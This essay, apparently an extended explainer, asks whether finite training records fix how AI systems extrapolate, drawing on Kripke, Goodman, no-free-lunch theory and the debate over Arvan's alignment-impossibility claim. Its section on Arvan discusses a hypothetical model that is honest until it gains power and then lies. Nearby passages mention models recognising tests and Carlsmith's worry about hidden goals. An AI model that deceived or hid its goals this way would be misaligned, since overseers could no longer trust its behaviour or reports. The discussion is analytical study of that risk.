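# Whether finite training histories determine how learned AI systems extrapolate

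## The question and the terms it needs

A teacher writes 2, 4, 6, 8 on a board and asks a pupil to continue. Most pupils write 10, 12, 14. But the four numbers also fit other rules, such as 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), where n is a number's position in the series. The product is zero for the first four positions, so this rule gives 2, 4, 6 and 8, but for the fifth position it gives 34. A pupil with this rule in mind would have made no mistake so far, and the teacher could not identify that pupil from the four numbers on the board.

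Engineers train a machine learning system on a finite number of cases, score its answers, and then use it on cases that nobody has scored. Philosophers discussed the human version of this problem long before. In Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a pupil learns to write number series, passes tests on them up to 1000, and then continues the "+2" series with 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he was going on in the same way. Saul Kripke later recast the puzzle with "plus" and an invented rival, "quus", which agrees with addition only on small numbers. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the puzzle to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*. In their version, the finite training data take the place of the pupil's exercises, and success on them does not by itself show that the model has learned the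 rule for further cases.

### What a learned system is

A learned system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Nearly all the systems at issue are neural networks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network as layers of connected units, loosely modelled on neurons, and defines a weight as the strength of a connection between two units. The input, such as a text, an image or the screen of a video game, enters the network as a string of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives according to its weights and passes the result to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the outputs score better.

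A toy system with two adjustable numbers, w and b, has all of these parts. Its input is a position n in the series and its output is w × n + b. If training starts from w = 0.5 and b = 1, the first four outputs are 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, while the board has 2, 4, 6 and 8. The learning algorithm measures the error, moves w and b a little in the direction that shrinks it, and repeats this until w is 2 and b is 0. The engineers then stop training and freeze both numbers. The system outputs 10 for position 5 and 1002 for position 501, although neither position was in its training data.

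Such a system can only draw a straight line. The rule that gives 34 traces a curve, so no set of examples could have taught it to the system. The examples determined only which straight line the system would draw. Large language models have billions of weights and can take on a far wider range of shapes, so it is much harder to see what their design rules out.

### Labels, rewards and policies

In supervised learning, each training case comes with a label, the output the system should have given. The labels in the toy example are the four numbers on the board. Language models are first trained with a variant that needs no human labelling. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, they learn to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it, so the label at each step is the token that comes next in the text.

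In reinforcement learning, the system acts and receives a number, called the reward, as a score for what it did, but it is not given the right answer. In the classroom, the teacher would let the pupil write any number and award one point or none, without revealing which number would have earned the point. The standard formal description has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action leads to the next state, and a reward function r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the aim as maximising the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of the rewards over time, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

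In this way the system learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability π(y | x) of taking action y in state x. In a video game, the state might be the current screen and the action a button press. For a language model, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as the action. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) instead treats the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, with the last layer of the network assigning a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The two descriptions agree because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. In both, the network is the policy, so "model" and "policy" mean the same thing.

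Bengio and colleagues distinguish rewards based on human preferences from rewards that a mechanical check can supply, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. A checking program could score answers to questions that nobody has asked yet, but a human rating exists only once somebody has given it. Developers therefore often train a second learned system, called a reward model, on people's comparisons between responses and use it to score new ones. The reward model is also trained on only finitely many comparisons, so the teacher's problem applies to its scoring too.

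The *training record* is the finite set of cases a system was trained on, with the system's outputs and the labels or rewards it received. The *training process* is everything that produced the system, including the record, the architecture (the layout of the network), the starting weights, the order of the data, the learning algorithm, and the random seed (a number that fixes the chance elements of the run). The toy system's record contains four positions, with the output and label for each. Its process also includes the decision to use a straight line.

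### Outside the training distribution

An *uncovered case* is a situation on which the system never received a label or a reward during training. It may still lie within the *training distribution*, which is the range and mix of situations from which the training cases come. Suppose the teacher draws a hundred exercises at random from the first 500 positions in the series. If position 137 is not drawn, it is uncovered but still within the training distribution, because it was as likely to be drawn as any other position in that range. Position 501 is also uncovered, but it is *out of distribution* because it could not have been drawn.

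*Distribution shift* is the change from the training distribution to a different one. The range of inputs may change, as when a system trained on sums of short numbers is given long ones. Barman and colleagues favour this example because more digits make the input bigger without changing the rule of addition. The proportions of different cases may also change without any new kind of case appearing. A driving system trained mostly by day and then used mostly at night faces a shift, even if its training data included some night scenes.

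"Out-of-distribution" is sometimes used more broadly. Bengio and colleagues define an out-of-distribution failure as one on inputs, environments or tasks "not encountered during training", which would include position 137. The narrower sense is more useful for forecasting. A random sample of exercises supports an estimate of how often the pupil will be right on other exercises drawn in the same way. Barman and colleagues accept that the same holds for language models, but they question whether new cases will follow the old distribution. The boundary of a large language model's training distribution is also unclear, because the training text comes from across the internet and nobody can survey all of it, so whether a given prompt lies outside it is often a matter of degree.

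### Implication, causation and correctness

The *extension* of a rule or learned behaviour is how it continues into uncovered cases. There are three questions to ask about extension, and an answer to one is easily mistaken for an answer to another.

The training record logically implies one extension only if every rule that fits the whole record gives the same outputs everywhere else. The four numbers on the board don't meet this condition, because some rules that fit them give 10 as the fifth term and others give 34. Philosophers of science call this *underdetermination*: several incompatible rules fit the same finite evidence equally well. If we assume the rule is a straight line, any two of the four numbers determine it. But that assumption isn't in the record, so somebody or something has to supply it.

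The whole training process does cause one extension, and this is almost trivially true. Once training has ended and the weights stay fixed, the network is a mathematical function that assigns a definite probability to each possible output for any input of the right form, familiar or not. The particular output may still vary between runs, because language models usually draw a token at random from these probabilities, and rounding differences between chips can shift the probabilities slightly. The only real condition is that the weights stay fixed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) adopts this condition for simplicity by assuming separate phases of training and deployment. A system that keeps learning in use has a different function after each update, but it still has one function at any given moment.

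This easy answer does not answer the question about implication. Two networks could both reproduce the "+2" series up to 1000, after which one most probably outputs 1002 and the other 1004. Each has fixed weights and a definite distribution over what comes next. Their training records could be identical, in which case the difference must come from the rest of the process, perhaps the starting weights or the order of the exercises. So the fact that a process led to one extension is no evidence that the record alone required it.

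It also doesn't help with correctness, because the network that outputs 1004 is as definite as the other one. *Philosophical Investigations* separates these matters in several places. The remark that a formula determines the steps can mean that people, through their training, all get the same value for y when they use y = x². It can also be about the kind of formula, since y = x² fixes one y for every x and y ≠ x² does not. Wittgenstein contrasts being causally determined with being logically determined, and asks whether "How am I able to obey a rule?" is a question about causes or about justification. Saying that someone was trained to react to a signpost in a certain way explains how the reaction came about, but not what going by the signpost consists in.

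Wittgenstein's remarks about machines apply fairly well to neural networks. He observed that people talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts can bend, break or melt. They are thinking of the machine as a diagram from which its movements can be derived. A network's weights are both a physical state of a computer and a formula that could be written out. The formula fixes every output with a certainty that no physical machine has, but it determines only what the network computes and doesn't establish that the network has the right rule.

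According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), a continuation is correct if it accords with the rule the person is following. If the rule is "add 2", then after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 the numbers 12, 14, 16 accord with it and 13, 19, 20 do not. Correctness here concerns what someone ought to write, which can differ from what they will write. But Ginsborg (2020), in *Wittgenstein on Going On*, holds that the pupil who writes 1004 goes wrong in a more primitive sense, by failing to accord with what he did before, whether or not anyone had a rule in mind.

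For a learned system, we must also say which rule decides whether an extension is right. It might be the *intended goal* (what the designers wanted the system to pursue), the reward function as written, or the ordinary public meaning of a word such as "plus". These standards can conflict. Ngo and colleagues call a reward function misspecified to the extent that its rewards fail to match its designer's actual preferences, and an extension that is right by such a function may be wrong by the intended goal. Even if the rewards are correct on every training case, the system can still extrapolate in a way its designers reject. For example, agents in the video game CoinRun ran to the end of the level after researchers had moved the coin elsewhere.

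### Why a developer has to care

A developer can inspect the full training record, including the system's outputs and the scores they received. But the decision to release the system depends on what it will do in situations outside that record. Ngo and colleagues expect that as systems come to need fewer examples to learn a task, more of their behaviour on complex tasks will depend on how they generalise to situations unlike those in training.

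Testing helps, since the developer can run the finished network on any new input, but there are too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different sequences of only ten tokens. Most of these are gibberish, but real prompts run to thousands of tokens. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings where developers typically cannot anticipate and test every possible use. They add that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a test may be a different sort of case from the one the developer wants to know about.

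They judge overall that the behaviour of general-purpose systems is often hard to predict "even for developers". That is compatible with the easy answer about causation. The developer has the weights, and the weights fix what the network will do with every possible input. But to learn what it will do with a particular input, the developer must either run the network on it or find a regularity in how trained systems extrapolate from their training records that is reliable enough to predict the output.

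## The argument that finite use fixes no rule

A regularity in how trained systems extrapolate would itself rest on a finite number of past cases, and someone would have to extend it to new ones. David Hume argued in 1739 that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Nelson Goodman added in 1955 that even people who agree that the future will resemble the past still have to say in what respect.

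### Grue

Goodman made his point with an invented colour word, "grue". His definition depended on when people examine an object. *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (Dorst, 2014) gives a simpler one. With the date moved to 2030, an object is grue at a given time before 2030 if it is green at that time, and at a given time from 2030 onward if it is blue at that time.

Every emerald observed so far was green at the time. It was also grue, because all the observations took place before 2030. So the same emeralds fit both "all emeralds are always green" and "all emeralds are always grue", although the two statements imply different colours for an emerald dug up in 2031. Nearly everyone would expect a green one. Goodman asked what makes that prediction acceptable and the prediction of blue unacceptable.

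Goodman argued that "grue" is not defective just because its definition mentions a date, since which definitions need a date depends on the words we start with. Suppose "bleen" describes things that are blue before 2030 and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as "grue before 2030 and bleen from then on". An appeal to simplicity has the same problem. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, recounts Goodman's view that what counts as simple depends on the language we use. Aaronson adds that people who define their basic concepts "against the grain of the world" should not be surprised when their predictions fail. That seems right, but it assumes that we can already tell which concepts fit the world.

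Goodman's answer was *entrenchment*, meaning a predicate's history of use. People have long made predictions with "green" and hardly ever with "grue", so "green" is the one to extend. Many philosophers find this too accidental to support a logic of induction. As Dorst explains, they want a justification, whereas Goodman thought the task was to describe accurately which inferences we accept. On Goodman's view, we amend a rule if it yields an inference we refuse to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Once rules and inferences agree, he thought, no further justification is available or needed.

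Dorst objects on different grounds that facts about entrenchment are no easier to establish than facts about which classes matter in nature. People have often said "green", but if they had meant grue by it, they would have said all the same things before 2030, and grue would be the entrenched property. To rule this out we need to know what past speakers meant, and our only evidence is their past use. The riddle is still open, and Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, offers a new solution. He insists that ruling out "grue" alone would not be enough, since Goodman meant it only as a minimal example.

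### Wittgenstein's paradox and Kripke's sceptic

The pupil who wrote 1004 after 1000 appears at the start of a long series of remarks on rules in Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*. According to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), the central remark is §201, which states a paradox. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) quotes it as saying that "no course of action could be determined by a rule", because we can make any course of action accord with the rule. The teacher might explain that "add 2" means skipping one number each time, but the pupil could understand this as skipping one number up to 1000 and three after that. Any further explanation would consist of more words that the pupil could also take in an unexpected way.

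Wittgenstein concluded that following a rule cannot always be a matter of interpreting it, but not that rules are empty. He connected following a rule with custom, training and correction.

Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned the paradox into a challenge from an imaginary sceptic, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in detail. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Somebody asks you for 68 + 57 and you answer 125. The sceptic suggests that in the past you used "plus" for a different function, quus:

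x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past sums fit quus as well as they fit addition. The sceptic says that to go on using "plus" as you did before, you should answer 5. Kripke admits that this is a wild suggestion. But if it is false, some fact about you must make it false, and the sceptic asks what that fact is.

The sceptic allows you a perfect memory and complete access to everything in your mind and your past behaviour. If you still can't find a fact that made it true that you meant plus, the sceptic concludes that there was none. And if there was no such fact about the past, there can be none about the present, because the argument doesn't depend on the date. Kripke is therefore asking what fact, if any, makes it true that somebody means plus, rather than how we could find out what they mean.

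Dorst retells how Kripke's sceptic answers someone who says they learned a method for adding, not just a set of examples. Suppose the method for adding x and y is to count out a heap of x marbles and a heap of y marbles, push them together, and count the result. The sceptic asks what you meant by "count". Perhaps you meant *quount*, which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 when the heap came from joining two heaps, at least one of which held 57 marbles or more. You have used "count" only finitely many times too, so explaining "plus" by counting leaves the same doubt about "count".

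### What an answer has to do

Kripke requires the missing fact to make it true that you meant plus and not quus, and to show why you are justified in answering 125.

Few philosophers dispute that whatever fact determines what someone means by "+" must pick out the right function, a requirement the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the extensionality condition. The fact must make 110 the correct answer to 55 + 55 and 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57, and it must do the same for every other pair of numbers, however large.

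The demand for justification, the normativity condition, is much more controversial. On one common reading, if you mean plus, you are obliged to give the sum, so a fact about what you will answer is the wrong kind of fact. Critics such as Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that meaning creates obligations in this way. They can accept that 5 is incorrect but deny that meaning alone forbids you to say it. Others take Kripke to be asking for guidance, so that what you meant gives you a reason for your answer and you aren't just guessing. The disagreement affects how hard the sceptic is to answer, since a fact that fixed the right function but gave you no reason for your answer would satisfy some of these philosophers and not others.

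### Dispositions and machines

According to dispositional theories, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Your dispositions cover more than the sums you have done, since they include the answers you would have given to other sums. But they do not cover every sum, because some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers, and your dispositions will then fit both functions.

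Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions have the same open-endedness. A glass is disposed to break if struck on the star Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Paul Boghossian pointed out that we can imagine the same glass, with the same physical structure, on Alpha Centauri, but to imagine you adding the enormous numbers, we might have to give you a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain you would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, so what you would do with it is little evidence of your dispositions now.

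Mistakes are a harder problem for the dispositional theory. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith's dispositions fix what Smith means, then 28 is the correct value of the function Smith means, and Smith has made no mistake. Jared Warren (2020) proposed counting only a speaker's stable responses in normal conditions, when the speaker is sober, rested and clear-headed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a clear-headed speaker who nearly always gives the sum might still mean some other function and be getting it wrong. A dispositionalist can fairly object that this assumes what is at issue, because on the theory, to mean plus is just to have this disposition. The objection that dispositions concern what people will say and not what they should say also remains, at least for those who accept the strong normativity condition.

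Kripke also argued that pointing to a machine whose operations embody addition, perhaps one inside your head, does not answer the sceptic. A program written on paper consists of symbols that the sceptic can reinterpret like any others. A physical machine handles only finitely many numbers, and its parts can fail. If it outputs 5 for 68 + 57, it could be a broken adder or a working quadder. Kripke held that the difference depends on what its designer intended, and that the object alone does not settle it.

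### Simplicity, natural properties and primitive meaning

Kripke objected that the apparent simplicity of addition cannot favour it over quaddition, because simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only once we know what would make either of them true, and that is what is in doubt. He and Crispin Wright also noted that you simply know 125 is the answer that fits what you mean by "plus", without looking for the neatest theory of your past behaviour. Measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest description would not remove Goodman's worry either, because that length depends on the language of the description.

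David Lewis thought that the world helps settle what a word means, because some properties are more natural than others and a word refers to the most natural property that fits its use. Green is more natural than grue, and adding is more natural than quadding. Lewis called quadding "worse by a disjunction" because it involves doing one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Carla Merino-Rajme argues that even if Lewis's proposal picks out the right function, it does not show why the speaker is justified in applying it. The proposal also leaves speakers little part in deciding what their words mean.

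A third group of philosophers refuses to explain meaning in more basic terms. On their view, the fact that you meant addition is primitive and unlike any other kind of fact. Kripke found this desperate, and thought it left unexplained how a finite state of mind could rule out every quus-like reading. Boghossian, who is sympathetic to this view of thoughts, replied that Kripke had not shown anything wrong with such primitive facts. John McDowell goes further and rejects the assumption that whatever is in your mind needs interpreting before it can determine what you should do. Without that assumption, no regress of interpretations arises.

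Even so, a primitive fact has to guide you somehow. If you apply a rule by inferring what it requires in a particular case, the inference itself follows a rule, and Boghossian argues that this starts a new regress. Alexander Miller answers that a person trained in the practice applies the rule directly, without any inference. This may describe adding accurately, but it doesn't explain the notions of training and practice any further, as Miller accepts.

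### The practice of a community

Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, proposed that we stop looking for a fact about Jones that settles which rule Jones follows. We say that Jones means addition when Jones's answers agree with ours often enough, especially in simple cases, and any mistakes are not bizarre. Saying so is useful because, if you want five apples, it helps to know which grocers count as you do. On this view, a continuation is correct if it survives correction by other people, and no fact about Jones considered alone makes it correct.

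Boghossian, Hattiangadi and Miller all object that this proposal undermines itself. "Say that Jones means addition only when Jones's answers agree with ours" is a rule. If there are no facts about what accords with a rule, there are no facts about whether we are following this one. Moreover, although a community can catch more errors than a person working alone, it too has corrected only finitely many sums, so some version of quus agrees with every correction that anyone has ever made.

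The debate remains unresolved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats dispositional theories and theories of primitive meaning as the two most widely discussed accounts of the missing fact. Philosophers who accept primitive meaning still disagree about whether speakers need a community with shared practices or only someone to talk to. Hannah Ginsborg and Robert Brandom have each proposed an intermediate view, in which meaning rests on dispositions or speech acts that people treat as appropriate. Their critics reply that a pattern of approved responses also fits more than one rule. Lewis's view has received less attention in this debate than the others.

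### What carries over to a trained network

Trained networks avoid part of this problem. A network's weights fix an output for every input of the right form, so within that range it has none of the gaps found in human dispositions. Gaps remain only for inputs outside that range, such as sums too long for the limited length of text that a typical language model accepts.

The problem of mistakes applies fully to neural networks. Suppose a network outputs 5 for 68 + 57. One engineer describes it as a faulty adder, and another describes it as a quadder that is working correctly. They can agree about every weight and every possible output, and further study of the network would not show which of them is right. Kripke said of machines that what counts as a fault depends on what the designer intended. *Pragmatist Intelligence* (2024) defends a similar view of neural networks, on which an output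 is right or wrong only relative to a target function. This relative standard is usually enough for a developer, who wanted addition and can therefore count 5 as an error whichever rule we attribute to the network.

Some writers think the uncertainty about which rule a system follows is harmless. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope discuss an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies, but nearly all the small black dots in its pond are flies, so snapping at black dots would have fed it equally well. Fodor asked which one the frog is aiming at. Belrose and Pope answer that goals are descriptions people give of behaviour, and that nature contains no exact inner goal that evolution could have got right or wrong. This resembles the sceptic's conclusion, but Belrose and Pope don't find it troubling.

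But whether the frog will snap at moving black dots on a screen has a definite answer. Rules that agree on every possible input raise only Kripke's question. If two rules agree on the training record but disagree on uncovered cases, there is also a question about future behaviour, which is the one a developer needs to answer. The weights determine that answer, so the developer is closer to Goodman's observer of emeralds, who just doesn't know yet, than to Kripke's speaker, who has all the facts and still can't find one that determines which rule they meant.

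Unlike that observer, a developer can also look inside the system. In the toy system whose output was w × n + b, a developer who reads w = 2 and b = 0 knows the output for every position, which rules out any rule that departs from the "+2" series at 1000. Large networks are much harder to read. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for matching a language model's internal patterns with beliefs or intentions are too fragile to be relied on alone. A researcher who labels part of a network "addition" usually does so because its activity matched sums in the cases examined. The researcher then has to extend the label to unexamined cases, as with "green".

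A network may also extend different properties to new cases than people would. We may find the likeness between green things obvious because noticing it was useful to our ancestors. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects Goodman's riddle with research on images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Some of the features that cause these errors do predict the right labels, but people can't make sense of them. So a network may succeed on its training cases partly by using a predicate that seems about as strange to us as "grue".

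### Tests as more finite use

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to the tests that developers run. They treat language models as a working version of the idea that a word's meaning is its use, since a model learns each word from the contexts in which it occurs. Testing a model on out-of-distribution cases extends the history of use, but that history is still finite. If a model passes on sums of up to 100 digits, a rule that differs from addition starting at 101 digits fits the record as well as addition does.

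Barman and colleagues consider several replies to the sceptic. Training gives a model a probability for any new context, much like a disposition, but the sceptic can ask whether the disposition is for plus or for quus. A developer could build in a bias towards the right rule. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure, but this shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. They deny that *learning in the limit*, a theory of what a learner would eventually settle on if its sample grew for ever, meets Kripke's challenge. Even if a learner has settled on the right rule, nothing in its finite sample shows that it has done so. On shared practice, they observe that people go on correcting a speaker, whereas a benchmark contains only past judgements.

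The argument supports the recommendation not to treat success on a fixed set of test cases as proof. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a similar limit on tests of alignment, meaning tests of whether a system's aims match human ones. Such tests can narrow the possibilities to a class of systems that would all behave alike under them. A developer can learn a good deal from that, but not which system in the class they are testing.

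Barman and colleagues also claim that, because of Kripke's argument, we should not expect models to learn rules from finite use, and they cite experiments in which models' accuracy at addition collapsed on numbers longer than those in training. The argument doesn't support that expectation, because it applies equally to an accountant who has never made an error and to a model that gets every sum right. Its conclusion is that the record leaves both extensions open, which gives no basis for predicting which one a model will show. The collapse is evidence about those models and how developers trained them.

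As a remedy, they propose testing whether a model can state a general rule and then apply it. One of their results, which fits Kripke's marbles rather well, shows that a model can write the correct formula and still not apply it reliably. They gave Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, school word problems and asked for a formula instead of a number. It wrote the correct formula for 191 of them. When it had to use those formulas on matching problems with new numbers, it answered 181 of the 191 correctly, but only 90 when the researchers extended the scale of the numbers.

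Others have taken a more practical lesson from Wittgenstein. People can also understand the same instruction differently, and they mostly agree because they share training, social groups and a culture. If so, a developer cannot settle how a system will understand an instruction just by wording it more exactly, since even mathematical notation depends on training in its use. It would make more sense to show the system many examples of how different groups of people carry out the instruction in real settings. This doesn't answer the sceptic, because the larger record is still finite, but it can eliminate particular wrong rules that a narrow record would allow, and a developer may care more about those than about quus.

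### Arvan's impossibility claim

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, draws a far stronger conclusion. His January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American, *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises what he calls a proof that nobody can reliably align AI with human values. A large language model could meet an unlimited variety of prompts and situations, and researchers can examine only a tiny part of them. They have never seen how a model behaves with real power over humanity, and they can't safely find out. Arvan compares two functions that a model might have learned, both of which fit the same data up to midnight on 1 January 2026. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at that moment, and then to lie.

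Like "grue", the deceptive function changes at a set date. That date has passed, but any later one would work as well. Arvan holds that studying a model's internal workings has the same weakness as testing, since it also yields evidence from only a small subset of cases. Writing better goals into the model does not help either, because the model might learn a deviant version of those too. The strongest form of the argument adds that misalignment is always far more likely than alignment, because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones.

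Arvan is right that a record of honest answers does not logically exclude a later lie, and that no test can reproduce every feature of a situation in which an AI really holds power. But Arvan describes the possible prompts as uncountably many, and for a model with fixed weights and a limited input length they are finite, though far too many to test them all. Such a model also has no access to the date unless its input reveals it. To lie from 2030 onwards, it would have to respond to a date, a news story or some other sign, and testers can fake these signs. They may fail to find the right one, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. These are serious practical obstacles, but they do not prove that no evidence could bear on whether the model will lie.

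Some objections come from a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, where someone posed essentially the same argument as a question without mentioning Arvan. The questioner began by noting that all our observations fit the theory that gravity will stop next year, the theory that it will stop the year after, and so on, yet we rely on gravity. The questioner thought AI was different because training can have complex unintended effects, so we can't assume that the simple hypothesis is true. But if that is the reason, the difference comes from what we know about training, not from the infinity of alternatives.

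A commenter there offered a closer comparison, the circuit that divides numbers in a computer chip. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so by Arvan's reasoning nobody could ensure that the circuit works. After a faulty divider led to a recall in 1994 that cost Intel 475 million dollars, the company turned to *formal verification*, mathematically proving that a design meets its specification. According to the commenter, Intel then avoided another major recall of that kind for thirty years. This example refutes the general principle that finite testing leaves us with no assurance. It helps less with language models, because a goal like "tell humans the truth" lacks the exact specification that division has.

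The argument would also undermine trust in people. A colleague's thirty-year record of honesty fits the rule "be honest until retirement" as well as it fits "be honest". Arvan partly accepts the comparison, and concludes that we can align AI adequately only as we align human beings, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad. But these methods also depend on extrapolating from a finite record, since a system that has responded to deterrence so far might be following the rule "respond to deterrence until 2030". If the argument ruled out justified confidence, it would also rule out justified confidence in Arvan's remedy.

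A defender of Arvan might reply that we have better grounds for trusting people, because we share a biology and much of our upbringing with them and know from many earlier cases how honest colleagues tend to turn out. This is a good reply, and it probably justifies more caution about AI than about a colleague. But it relies on a difference in background knowledge and no longer on the purely logical argument, since an unlimited number of rules fit a colleague's record too.

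The claim about probability fails for a separate reason, which is that the number of rules does not determine what probabilities to assign them. We could assign 1/2 to the rule "always tell the truth", and 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on to rules on which the lying starts in year one, year two, year three and so on. The infinitely many deceptive rules would together be exactly as probable as the single honest one, and after ten years without a lie, the probability of the honest rule would rise to 1024/1025, or about 99.9 per cent. Someone else could also spread probability over infinitely many rules, but put most of it on a rule that starts the lying only when the model gains real power. Ten honest years without such power would not be evidence against that rule.

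Belrose and Pope make the same criticism with an example from machine learning. They are responding to the researcher Joe Carlsmith's argument that training might produce AI systems that hide their real goals, because so many different goals would lead a system to behave well in training. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible answers for each pair, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit all the examples. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers on nearly all other pairs. By counting alone, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it did well on them.

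They also report work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on new data. The resulting networks got nearly every training case right and did no better than chance on new ones. So the learning algorithm can reach bad solutions, but ordinary training hardly ever does. Both results show that counting functions is a poor way to predict what training produces. They show much less about unfamiliar situations, because the new sums and images came from the same range as the training ones, while a model with power over humanity would be far outside its training range.

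Defenders of counting arguments reply that we should count settings of the weights instead of functions, since many settings can produce the same function. The essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* uses Bertrand's paradox to show why the choice of what to count matters. Drawing a straight line "at random" across a circle, from edge to edge, has no definite meaning until we say how the line is chosen. The chance that the line is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle.

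One commenter on the essay objected that friendly goals would be rare on almost any reasonable way of counting. The essay's author replied that the great majority of DNA sequences that could produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse would presumably produce something without legs, yet mice have legs because evolution selected for them. The author added that nobody yet knows how hard it is to set up a training process that selects as reliably for AI systems that won't kill us.

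## How much a finite record leaves open, in mathematics

The number of rules that fit a record measures how much the record leaves open, though it is a poor guide to which rule a learner will pick. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example, using bowls of oatmeal, that is small enough for us to list every rule. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, so there are 2³ = 8 kinds. A rule marks each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

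Suppose a learner has tried six of the eight kinds of oatmeal and liked none of them. That eliminates 252 of the 256 possible rules. The other four differ only on the last two kinds: both are tasty, neither is, only the first is, or only the second is. Whatever the learner guesses about those two kinds, one rule makes both guesses right, two make one right, and one makes both wrong. If we give the four rules equal weight, the learner is right half the time on average. A learner who expects the last two kinds to be bad like the first six does no better on this average than one who expects them to be tasty because the first six were not.

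### No free lunch

David Wolpert published the general result, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, in the 1990s. In the theorem, a learning algorithm is any function that takes a set of labelled examples and returns a rule. Its off-training-set error is how often that rule is wrong on inputs outside the examples. For yes-or-no tasks, every algorithm has an expected off-training-set error of exactly 1/2, averaged uniformly over all the functions that could have produced the labels.

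The No Free Lunch theorems apply even to perverse algorithms. Engineers often choose between algorithms by *cross-validation*, which means holding back part of the data, training each candidate on the rest, and keeping the one that does best on the part held back. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares this with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst. Averaged uniformly over all possible problems, the two methods perform equally well.

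The uniform average also limits the theorem. Giving all 256 oatmeal rules equal weight amounts to tossing a fair coin to decide whether each kind of bowl is tasty. The results for any number of kinds then carry no information about the next, so all algorithms do equally badly at predicting it. Under the same assumption, a photograph that differs by one pixel from a labelled picture of a cat is as likely to show something else as to show a cat. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an early reply by Rao and colleagues, who called this a universe "in which learning is impossible".

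Wolpert uses the uniform distribution as a tool for studying other distributions, not as a description of our universe. His main point is that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it meets. He adds that showing real problems are not uniformly distributed would not be enough to justify cross-validation, because a non-uniform distribution could favour anti-cross-validation just as easily. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) fills this gap by arguing that the problems people care about share a good deal of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it.

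Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging because they see no reason to accept that any probability distribution governs all possible learning problems, let alone a uniform one. They keep a weaker statement that needs no average. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In the oatmeal case, whichever of the four rules the learner picks, the rule that gives the opposite answers on the two untried kinds also fits the record. If that opposite rule is true, the learner is wrong about both kinds, and an algorithm that returned the opposite rule would be right.

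So when a real learner does well on new cases, the explanation lies partly in its inductive bias and not only in its data. This doesn't make success unlikely, and the network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples is consistent with the theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take the bias as a separate input, in the form of a set of candidate rules that the engineer supplies along with the data. Mathematicians have proved useful guarantees about how well such algorithms do compared with the best rule in that set.

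### Guarantees for more cases of the same kind

Statistical learning theory assumes that the training cases and the new cases come independently from one distribution, which may be unknown. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives a no-free-lunch theorem for this setting, so the assumption alone does not make any learner better than the rest, though it does support a different kind of guarantee.

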